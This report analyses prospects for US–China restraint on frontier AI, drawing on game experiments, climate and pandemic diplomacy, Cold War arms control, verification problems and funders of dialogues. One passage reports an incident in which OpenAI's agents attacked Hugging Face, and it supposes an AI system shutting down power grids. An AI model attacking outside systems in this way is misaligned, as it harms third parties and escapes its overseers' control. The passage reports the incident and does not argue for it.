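Psychologists and economists have tested whether people behave as these games predict. In the most famous study, in the summer of 1954, Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys aged about eleven, all strangers, to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They divided the boys into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and kept them apart for about a week. Then they held a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The groups burned each other's flags, raided each other's cabins, and threw food when the staff brought them together for meals.

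The staff then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, including a failure of the camp's water supply and a food truck that had to be pulled with a rope. Eagles made up 6.4% of the friends the Rattlers named after the tournament and 36.4% by the end. The share of Rattlers among the friends the Eagles named rose from 7.5% to 23.2%.

Sherif's experiment used only one pair of groups, with no comparison group, and the staff had arranged both the conflict and its resolution. The psychologist Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018) describes a camp that Sherif ran in 1953 and abandoned when the boys refused to turn on each other and began to suspect the staff. In 1983, Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer looked for the same hostility among about thirty scouts who already knew one another. Competition did not make them hostile, which suggests that the boys' earlier relationships matter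 as much as the contest.

Sherif himself had little faith in common enemies. At a 1949 camp, his team united two hostile groups for a ball game against outsiders. Hostility fell, but he thought a common enemy only moves the conflict to a larger scale, and at Robbers Cave he used shared problems instead. In 2002, Gary Bornstein, Uri Gneezy and Rosemarie Nagel found more benefit in having a rival. They had groups of seven play a game much like a stag hunt, in which everyone's earnings depended on the lowest effort any member made. Groups competing against another group coordinated on higher effort than groups playing alone.

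In a 1977 experiment, Stephen Worchel, Virginia Andreoli and Robert Folger had groups compete, cooperate or work separately, then gave them a joint task and controlled whether it succeeded. Working together usually made the groups like each other more, even when they failed. But groups that had competed first liked each other less than before if the joint task failed. Washington and Beijing most resemble the groups that had competed, so a badly prepared joint project might do more harm than having no project at all.

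Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the argument about AI, a 2008 study of dangerous climate change. They gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, members chose to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it fell short, everyone faced a known chance of losing what they had left. When that chance was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50% one did, and at 10% none did.

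The failures at 10% make sense because a player who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, while paying a fair share left only €20. At 90%, paying a fair share was far better than letting the fund fail, yet half of the groups still failed. The players were students with no history of rivalry, and they agreed about the odds because the experimenters had announced them.

In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a different condition, uncertainty about the threshold for avoiding catastrophe. In their game, groups of ten usually avoided catastrophe when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute. When they knew only that the threshold lay within a range, contributions collapsed and catastrophe became almost certain. Nobody knows how much computation makes an AI system uncontrollable, and even Scher and colleagues offer 10^24 operations only as a rough proxy. On this evidence,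 uncertainty about the threshold may be a bigger obstacle to cooperation than disagreement about how bad the catastrophe would be.

Experiments on groups of people are still weak evidence about how states behave. At Robbers Cave, adults chose problems the boys could solve and sent everyone home after three weeks, whereas no authority stands above the United States and China. Several of these studies measured liking between groups, which governments don't need in order to sign treaties. Leaders also answer to parties, companies and armed forces at home. Unlike a student who gives up €20 in an experiment, they must consider whether today's partner will use its gains against them in a later conflict.

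### How great powers have responded to threats to humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, studied states directly, asking why great powers treat some dangers to all humanity as emergencies and not others. He used the term "macrosecuritization" for an attempt by someone with authority to present an issue as a threat to humanity's survival and call for extraordinary action. He defined the attempt as a failure if states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralise the danger.

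*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay Futerman posted under the name Deogin (2024), summarises Sears's ten cases. Four were at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. The failures were international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI. Sears found that attempts failed when leaders saw the issue as a matter of national security and feared a rival more than the danger itself. The sceptical state in the worked example behaves the same way.

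The score of four out of ten is open to dispute. Haydn Belfield, an existential risk researcher at Cambridge who knew Sears, questioned it in an obituary, *Nathan Sears* (2023). He asked how the Biological Weapons Convention could count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme ever. He also thought Sears had left out a good example of cooperation, the limits on anti-ballistic missiles. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, judged that every such attempt on nuclear weapons and climate change had failed so far, though Sears had counted two nuclear successes.

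Sears's explanation is also partly circular. It attributes success to agreement among the great powers that humanity faced an emergency, but that agreement is a large part of what success means. How much the great powers had to give up may explain as much. Chemical companies could make substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Non-proliferation mostly restricted countries that had no bomb. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, before negotiating the convention. The efforts that failed would have required great powers to give up nuclear arsenals or cheap energy. A cap on frontier AI looks more like these, because both governments regard AI as a source of wealth and military power.

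Futerman was more hopeful, arguing that people create these frames and can therefore change them, as scientists did with some success on the ozone hole and nuclear winter. He was attacking a widely read essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in which "national security" appears 31 times and "humanity" six. If Futerman is right, even a proposal that both governments ignore might do some good by keeping attention on the danger from superintelligence rather than from China. But this benefit would be very hard to measure, so a proposer could keep believing in it indefinitely.

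### Climate talks

Sears counts climate change among the failures, yet for a time it was the best example of American and Chinese cooperation. In November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China would peak its carbon dioxide emissions by around 2030 and get about a fifth of its energy from non-fossil sources. The announcement helped make the Paris Agreement possible a year later.

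Believers in the shared-threat argument can fairly cite this accord, since both governments named limits and each wanted to see the other's. But each chose its own limit, and neither could punish the other for exceeding it. China also had domestic reasons to burn less coal, including urban smog. The accord went further than a parallel statement but fell well short of what Scher and colleagues want for AI.

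Climate cooperation also depended on who was the American president. Donald Trump, who did not share Obama's view of the danger, announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Joe Biden rejoined in 2021 and tried to keep climate talks separate from other disputes. That September, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the American envoy John Kerry that the climate "oasis" the Americans hoped for would sooner or later become desert if the rest of the relationship was desert.

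In August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, although neither government had changed its mind about the climate. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks about a hundred days later, and in November 2023 the two governments issued a joint statement on renewable energy and methane. Trump began a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2025.

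One can read this history as proof either that cooperation survives a crisis or that an unrelated dispute can stop it overnight. A gap of a hundred days hardly matters for climate policy, but an AI agreement that relied on regular inspections would be much more fragile, because a developer might train a new model while the inspectors were away.

### The pandemic

COVID-19 looked like a better test, because the virus threatened both countries within weeks. They had also worked together on earlier outbreaks. American disease specialists had worked in Beijing after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and both countries sent help to West Africa during the Ebola epidemic of 2014. But Reuters reported in March 2020 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in China from about 47 to about 14 since Trump took office.

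Scientists cooperated quickly. A Chinese team and an Australian colleague published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. American experts also joined the World Health Organization's mission to China in February.

The governments did much worse at cooperating. In March 2020, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that American soldiers had brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump began to call it the "Chinese virus". In May, Trump said the United States would leave the World Health Organization, which he accused China of controlling. In July 2021, China rejected the organisation's plan for a further study of the virus's origins, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. The organisation estimated that the pandemic caused almost 15 million excess deaths in its first two years.

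The pandemic threatened both countries, but each could do a great deal to protect itself alone by closing borders and buying or developing vaccines. Blaming the other was also politically useful at home. The payoffs in a stag hunt leave out both temptations.

After the September 2026 summit, *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) urged the two governments to build an early-warning system for AI. Yang wrote that nuclear arsenals belong to a few states and sit in known places, while most AI risk can't be located this way. The pathogen comparison may well describe the danger better, but American and Chinese leaders have already faced a real pathogen together, COVID-19, and the result was not encouraging for cooperation.

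### Whether AI would be different

Defenders of the proposals can reply that AI harm might come faster than climate change and be easier to trace than a virus. Governments can put off decisions about rising temperatures from week to week, but they would have to respond immediately if an AI system shut down power grids in both countries. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, whereas investigators might be able to identify the AI model responsible for a shutdown from computer logs. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published a technical report and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published its own investigation, both by the end of August 2026.

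This reply is partly convincing. A clear incident could raise a sceptical government's estimate of the danger, and in the worked example that estimate only has to slightly more than double for restraint to become possible. The speed of a threat is a weaker reason to expect cooperation. COVID-19 spread quickly and the two governments still quarrelled, and a sudden loss of control might leave no time to negotiate.

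Tracing the source would also be harder in other cases than it was for OpenAI, which was investigating its own agents and chose to publish what it found. If a Chinese model attacked an American hospital, Washington would have to decide whether it was an accident or an order from Beijing. Knowing which company made the model would not reveal who was using it. Yang notes that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers reach many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September.

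Even correctly identifying who was responsible could make agreement harder. Inspectors need to know who broke a rule, but before any rules exist, naming a culprit mainly gives the other side someone to blame. The first known outbreak of COVID-19 was in China, and that fact alone fed years of accusations.

A better argument for optimism concerns the number of people who would have to change their behaviour. Charlie Andrade, an American student, made it in a prize essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). He contrasted the roughly 50,000 exporters who frustrated American trade policy with the two dozen or so organisations at the frontier of AI, whose chief executives the governments could summon by name. Limits on carbon touch almost every business and household, while limits on frontier training would at first touch very few. (Andrade is less convincing on history. He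 wrote that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons went further than anything the two governments had agreed on another shared problem in fifteen years, which overlooks the 2014 climate accord.)

Restraint is easier to check when there are few developers, but that doesn't make either government want restraint. Andrade also expects this advantage to fade as companies release powerful models that anyone can download and run privately, so he has much the same reason to act quickly as Scher and colleagues.

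## Cold War arms control as a model for AI proposals

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals, which together held more than 60,000 weapons at their peak. There are few better precedents for US–China restraint on AI, because the superpowers were enemies and the weapons mattered to them. But Cold War agreements ranged from a telegraph line to the destruction of a whole class of missiles, so what the precedent supports depends on which agreement a proposer has in mind.

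### What proposers take from the Cold War

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison made the comparison at length in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). Kissinger had negotiated with Moscow as Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and Allison had written a well-known study of the Cuban Missile Crisis. They argued that the superpowers discovered "islands of shared interests" while racing each other. Both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb away from other countries and from terrorists. Each also had a reason to hold back once either could destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

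Their immediate requests were modest. They wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss the risks of AI in private, then appoint an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists. They proposed that formal negotiations later produce an international framework and an agency comparable to the IAEA.

Kissinger and Allison acknowledged that the analogy has limits. Companies, not governments, lead AI development. Inspectors can count warheads, but the essence of AI is "conceptual". AI also advances too quickly for negotiations that take decades. They dismissed calls to pause AI, abolish it or put it under a global regulator as repeats of nuclear proposals that had failed because they required leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. The agency they proposed might meet the same objection, and they did not explain how it would avoid this. In *National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) again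 told readers to "consult history" and recommended the 2023 essay as a starting point.

Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, cite a smaller precedent, in which American scientists told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about technologies for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They want the United States and China to share methods of testing models and building safeguards, while keeping specific attack tactics and the inner workings of their models secret. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses a similar example, permissive action links, which are electronic locks that disable a weapon until someone enters the right code. A safer Soviet arsenal made Americans safer too, but neither country had to give up any warheads, so the locks are a good precedent for sharing safety methods but a poor one for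 a cap on training.

Opponents of binding limits also cite the Cold War. R Street values the Moscow–Washington hotline because it kept rivals talking in a crisis, and says it was not meant to produce treaties. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the September 2026 agreements with Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. It notes that the agreements include no means of verification.

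AI proposals may draw on Cold War arms control simply because there are very few other cases in which hostile nuclear powers negotiated limits on their own weapons. Nostalgia is a weaker explanation, though the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) came close to it when it described inventing arms control schemes as a "popular sport" among American academics and commentators. Nostalgia fits Kissinger best, since he was recommending a method he had once practised, but even he and Allison spent much of their essay on the differences. It also doesn't explain why Chinese writers use the same history. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, cited Cold War hotlines and arms control agreements as useful lessons, and China Daily, a state newspaper, published an article in November 2025 that offered Cold War cooperation as a model for AI safety research.

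### From the Baruch Plan to the agreements of 1963

The most ambitious nuclear proposal came early, in 1946, when a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, recommended an international authority to control atomic energy worldwide. The financier Bernard Baruch took a version of the plan to the United Nations and added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, wanted a ban on the bomb first and controls later. Stalin already had a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its first one in 1949.

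Kissinger and Allison report Gromyko's refusal but leave out the dispute over the order of the steps. That dispute matters for AI because the United States is ahead again. A country that is behind may fear having to submit to inspection while the leader keeps its lead. Scher and colleagues reduce this problem by applying the same thresholds to both sides. Amodei's plan is closer to Baruch's, since Washington would keep its export controls while seeking coordination.

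People who call for "an IAEA for AI" often want something closer to the international authority proposed in the 1946 Baruch Plan than to the IAEA itself. The IAEA, which began work in 1957, mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material into bombs. The United States, Russia and China choose which of their own civilian sites to offer for inspection, and the agency does not limit their warheads. An AI agency, by contrast, would have to restrain the two strongest powers first. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, add that Atoms for Peace, the American initiative that led to the IAEA, also spread technology and training that some countries later used in weapons programmes.

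The superpowers found it much easier to agree after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. During the crisis, important messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, and in August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

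The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Distant instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* documents in its appendix that Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites and that Moscow saw mandatory visits as espionage. Both sides kept testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A frightening crisis had produced an agreement, but only on tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

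Neither the test ban nor the hotline was a new idea in 1963. Test-ban talks had begun in 1958, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, had campaigned for a hotline since 1960. People who defend repeated proposals can cite Gorkin, because he asked for something governments had not adopted and a crisis then made them want it. But the hotline was a communications link and did not limit anyone's arsenal.

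The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was similar. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other, sometimes to the point of collision. The agreement required captains to keep their distance, signal their intentions and avoid simulated attacks, but it didn't require either navy to give up ships. The two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

*Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* says classical nuclear arms control is dead and looks to rules of conduct as an alternative. The United States and China have already tried something similar. In 1998 they agreed to hold regular talks on maritime safety, but a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, and China cancelled the talks in 2022, when it also suspended talks on climate.

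### What unofficial scientists contributed

Private experts took part in Cold War arms control efforts, which gives today's unofficial AI dialogues a precedent. Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957 to discuss nuclear dangers. The Pugwash conferences continued through some of the worst years of the rivalry.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet documents and interviews to trace the effects of such contacts. American scientists argued at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet–American study group that missile defences would provoke the other side into building more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected that argument when the Americans made it to him in 1967. Five years later, Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences. Evangelista concluded that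 the scientists had helped to change Soviet thinking. He also described how an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences arranged in 1986 for American scientists to install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, where Moscow had long refused to allow foreign monitors.

Evangelista thought that the Soviet system let few scientists reach the top leaders, but that those who did could sometimes change policy quickly. That might encourage people who talk to well-connected Chinese experts today, but it also means that years of meetings may achieve nothing if their message never reaches the top leaders.

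Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, studied the American side in a 1992 article. He found that a community of strategists and scientists had worked out the main ideas of arms control before the government adopted them. Several members then joined or advised the Kennedy administration, and the ideas spread to Soviet counterparts. Adler's account is close to the policy-window defence of AI proposals, with the important addition that the people with the ideas moved into government.

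Other historians give more weight to what governments already wanted. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argued that the search for strategic stability, the scientists' main theme, cannot fully explain the talks, because the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. If so, the scientists may have supplied a workable design for agreements that governments wanted for their own political reasons. That would still be a contribution, but it would not show that experts can persuade two reluctant governments to sign a treaty.

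### Why agreements are rare

Kissinger and Allison listed the ABM Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and New START among the achievements of arms control. They did not say that the United States had left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, or that Russia had suspended its participation in New START eight months before their essay appeared. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judged that rebuilding the old treaty-based approach was unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers". Proposers do remember the treaties better than their endings. (An ending or a violation does not make a treaty worthless. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that the ban on biological weapons probably reduced their importance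 a great deal despite large-scale Soviet cheating.)

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year. Its broad definition includes terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Nobody has a comparable count of failed attempts, so the figure cannot give a success rate.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why rivals spend heavily on weapons when an agreement could leave both better off. A state can ease fears of cheating by letting inspectors confirm that it is complying, but the inspectors may also see weak defences, new technology or the location of a target. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than comply.

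They put the first condition as an inequality. Leaving out the discount they apply to later gains, it is:

[s + d(1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward for compliance that a cheater would lose, G is the gain from the new weapon, and c is the cost of the effort. Suppose R is 10, G is 60 and c is 1. If a secret effort has a 5% chance of success in each period, inspectors need at least a 16% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 10%, they need 44%. If inspections with more than a 30% chance of detection would expose too many secrets, the two sides can limit only the weapon with the 5% chance of success, although both would gain from limiting either one.

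Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three sets of negotiations, including those over Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 war. The Iraqi security office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. American spies had joined earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, so he obstructed inspectors even after the programmes had stopped. The United States took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Similarly, a Chinese refusal to open data centres would not prove that China was training a forbidden model.

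Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could see being built, but did not limit armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would show how few military supplies it had. During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the SALT I talks of 1969–1972 succeeded after satellites made launchers easier to count.

The INF Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can overcome the problem. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not safely accept them itself. It later proposed access to one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections. The two sides then agreed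 to eliminate their intermediate-range land-based missiles.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it doesn't measure how often inspection problems prevent agreement. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves and had far better access to American deliberations than to Soviet ones. Still, their explanation fits agreements as different as the naval treaties and the test ban.

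Robert Wright's Nonzero essay *The coming US-China rapprochement* says that hawkish analysts who worry about AI safety think Washington can reach agreements with Beijing because it did so with Moscow while that relationship was hostile. Coe and Vaynman give this argument some support, agreeing that trust is unnecessary if monitoring is good enough. Vaynman also suggests that doubt about whether the other side would cheat probably helped to produce the INF Treaty. A government that is certain its rival will cheat won't sign an agreement. Political change in the rival state can make it less certain, and then a closely monitored agreement may be worth the risk. This gives proposers a reason to have drafts ready when relations are bad, though they can't predict from this when such a change will come. Wright doubts that narrow deals between enemies would be enough for AI and wants much closer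 economic and scientific ties.

The modest AI proposals mostly resemble Cold War measures that needed no inspectors. The ambitious ones resemble the Baruch Plan, which failed, or agreements that depended on new ways of checking compliance.

| Cold War measure | What it required | How each side checked | Closest AI request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (rejected) | International control of atomic energy | International inspectors | A shared institution that controls frontier AI |
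| Talks on weapon locks | Sharing some safety knowledge | No check needed | Exchanging testing methods |
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct link | Use of the link | AI incident channel |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Ending most kinds of test | Own detectors | No close match |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Rules for naval encounters | Crews' own observation | Xiao's lists of banned cyber operations |
| SALT I, 1972 | Limits on missile launchers | Satellites | A cap on large training runs, if outsiders could detect them |
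| INF Treaty, 1987 | Destroying a class of missiles | Inspectors and sensors | Scher and colleagues' monitored data centres |

### Whether China draws the same lessons

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May 2026 summit, argues that the Cold War model does not fit China. McGuire had worked on arms control with Russia before he led US policy on AI and China. He wrote that American–Soviet negotiations produced "zero substantive results" until the Cuban Missile Crisis gave leaders a visceral sense of responsibility, and that Chinese leaders have had no similar experience. He also reported that leading Chinese military strategists, whom he did not name, describe arms control as a "struggle" through which great powers protect their advantages, and think that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's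 decline.

"Zero" is too strong, because the Soviet Union accepted inspections under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, as Coe and Vaynman point out. But those inspections were far from Soviet military secrets, so the exception only slightly weakens McGuire's broader point about the crisis.

China has also had nuclear scares. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* traces the Chinese bomb to American nuclear threats during the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s. In 1969, after border fighting with the Soviet Union, Chinese leaders feared a Soviet nuclear attack and left Beijing. That crisis contributed to China's opening to the United States, but not to a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. Danger alone may not lead to arms control, because a frightened government can also seek weapons or allies.

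McGuire's account of Chinese suspicion has better support. In 1964, Beijing called the Limited Test Ban Treaty a "big fraud" meant to preserve the existing powers' nuclear monopoly. The suspicion had some basis, since Kennedy had told his negotiator in Moscow to explore ways of stopping the Chinese programme. The Union of Concerned Scientists says this view of arms control as a trick or a restraint has continued to influence Chinese policy.

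Chinese strategists who call arms control a struggle are partly right, because American governments have also treated it as a contest. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, counts military advantage among its traditional aims, alongside disarmament and stability, and shows how the Nixon administration combined them in the ABM Treaty. Washington sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse and the refusal to give the United States the "moral high ground".

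The claim about Soviet decline is harder to assess. A familiar Chinese account of the Soviet collapse blames the cost of trying to match American military spending. That account could support a case for limits, or at least restraint, and someone could believe it while thinking that Mikhail Gorbachev conceded too much. Without the texts McGuire has in mind, it is impossible to tell how many Chinese strategists hold the view he describes or whether it influences AI policy.

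According to Panda's *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control* (2020), Beijing justified its refusal to join nuclear talks by citing its much smaller arsenal and the special responsibility of Washington and Moscow. These reasons make sense without any theory about Soviet history. As Salib argued about AI, a country that is behind has little reason to accept a freeze. China has not refused arms control with every rival, however. In 1997, it agreed with Russia and three Central Asian states to limit troops near their shared borders and allow inspections.

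Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, agreed that the obstacles were serious but suggested a different remedy from McGuire's. Zhao (2020) wrote in *View From Beijing* that effective nuclear arms control with China would probably require confidence-building measures. McGuire would instead apply pressure, tightening export controls until the American lead in AI grew from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, so that China had reason to negotiate and to fear punishment for cheating. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* uses the Cuban missile crisis to argue nearly the opposite, that Washington should reassure Beijing before AI causes a crisis.

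Nuclear history gives McGuire's strategy mixed support. When the United States had a nuclear monopoly in 1946, Moscow refused the Baruch Plan and built a bomb. The first limits on strategic missiles came after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But the INF Treaty came after the United States deployed new missiles in Europe, when the Soviet economy was in trouble. Pressure also conflicts with the partnership that Kissinger and Allison wanted. As The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* pointed out, Washington would be asking China to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while using export controls to stop China itself.

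Some Chinese experts do favour measures drawn from the nuclear age. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a ban on autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry already handles AI. But Jiang and Xiao take part in unofficial dialogues with Americans, so they may favour cooperation more than the officers McGuire describes. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that a hotline would work as the Soviet one did, because Chinese officials will not speak to Washington until top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days.

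### What inspectors would have to count

Nuclear arms control benefited from the fact that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Producing either takes large, specialised facilities, which Coe and Vaynman note are few, slow and difficult to disguise. Turning the material into a weapon is a smaller job that a government could do quickly at many military bases. Inspectors therefore have a much better chance of enforcing a ban on production than a ban on weapon design.

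Proposals to cap computing power treat advanced chips as AI's version of enriched uranium. Like enriched uranium, the chips are hard to make, and they are hard to hide in large numbers. But they have many more civilian uses than weapons-grade uranium, and the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one. A finished model is even harder to control, because anyone who obtains the file can copy it. Limits on research into better training methods have the same weakness as a ban on weapon design.

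Dodge and Hochberg conclude that meaningful verification is impossible because a single model can draft a legal document and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. This argument is persuasive for limits on how people use AI, but less so for limits on the size of new training runs, where inspectors would look for computing power rather than intentions. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also saw serious obstacles to controlling military AI, but proposed early steps governments could take to improve the chances of later agreements.

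Aircraft between the world wars may be a closer match for AI than nuclear weapons. The United States rejected limits on military aircraft then because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended and the military one began. Coe and Vaynman observe that banning all motor vehicles, civilian and military, would have made land forces easier to limit, but governments would have had to give up the vehicles' economic value. Scher and colleagues accept much the same tradeoff in their AI proposal, which caps training for every purpose so that inspectors don't have to determine what a model is for.

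Inspections would still risk exposing secrets. AI data centres may hold fewer military secrets than missile factories, but they contain commercial ones and, in some cases, government work. The tamper-resistant devices that Scher and colleagues hope for would work much like the INF sensor. But if the other side's inspectors joined surprise searches for hidden chips, they would need something close to the "anytime, anywhere" access that Washington once demanded from Moscow and then decided it could not grant in return.

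## Grant records and the reasoning of effective-altruist and other funders

Private donors pay for many of the meetings where American and Chinese experts discuss AI, and for some of the organisations that draft treaties on it. Several of these donors publish a record of each grant, so readers can check whether the money goes to ambitious proposals and whether it arrived before the proposals did.

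### Who pays for what

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the largest funder associated with effective altruism. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, says Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere.

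Much more went to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that studies AI standards, computing power and international governance. Open Philanthropy first recommended $2,916,898 for salaries and running costs, then added $828,049 in April 2024 (Open Philanthropy, 2024). Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records the largest grant, $11,510,081 over two years.

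Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, donates through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks evaluators how to divide his money. He supported IDAIS in 2024. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) listed $34.33 million in recommended grants, including general support for MIRI and for the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. Most of MIRI's share was a pledge by Tallinn to match other donations.

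Founders Pledge makes smaller grants and aims them more directly at talks. Besides the AI dialogues in the table, it has paid for talks on nuclear weapons. Its *Reducing global risks* also describes a $429,000 grant in 2024 for a twice-yearly forum at the US National Academy of Sciences. The forum was meant to coordinate the scattered dialogues after policymakers complained that they could not see who was doing what.

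Some funders have no particular tie to effective altruism. The Packard Foundation, a large American foundation decades older than the movement, lists two grants for IDAIS in *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists the Berggruen Institute, a Californian think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, as funders of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but gives no amounts. Minderoo's founder, the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, gave the welcoming remarks at the public event recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

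| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Safe AI Forum | $1,167,513 | Not given | AI policy work |
| Open Philanthropy | IAPS | About $15.3 million in three grants | To April 2025 | General support |
| Tallinn | IDAIS | $500,000 | 2024 | General support |
| Packard Foundation | IDAIS | $300,000 and $150,000 | 2025 and 2026 | Scientists' dialogues |
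| Berggruen and Minderoo | Brookings–Tsinghua | Not published | By 2024 | AI in national security |
| Founders Pledge | Brookings | $100,000 | By 2024 | US–China AI dialogue |
| Founders Pledge | Carnegie China | $100,000 | By 2024 | US–China dialogue |
| Founders Pledge | INHR and a Chinese partner | €115,000 | By 2024 | Session on AI and biological risks |
| Founders Pledge and other donors | Carnegie Endowment | $300,000 | From December 2024 | Policy work and talks on frontier AI |
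| Founders Pledge | INHR | $200,000 | 2025 | US–China talks on AI and biology |
| Founders Pledge | Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | 2025 | Planning US–China talks on superintelligence |
| Founders Pledge | Brookings and Hoover Institution | $50,000 | 2025 | Briefing officials on their dialogue |
| Tallinn | MIRI | $1,607,000 | 2025 | General support |
| Tallinn | AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | 2025 | General support |

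These are small sums for international diplomacy. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that philanthropists give $1 million to $4 million a year to backchannel diplomacy involving the United States, and counts Founders Pledge among the largest funders. The estimate is part of an appeal for donations, so its author had a reason to stress how little others give.

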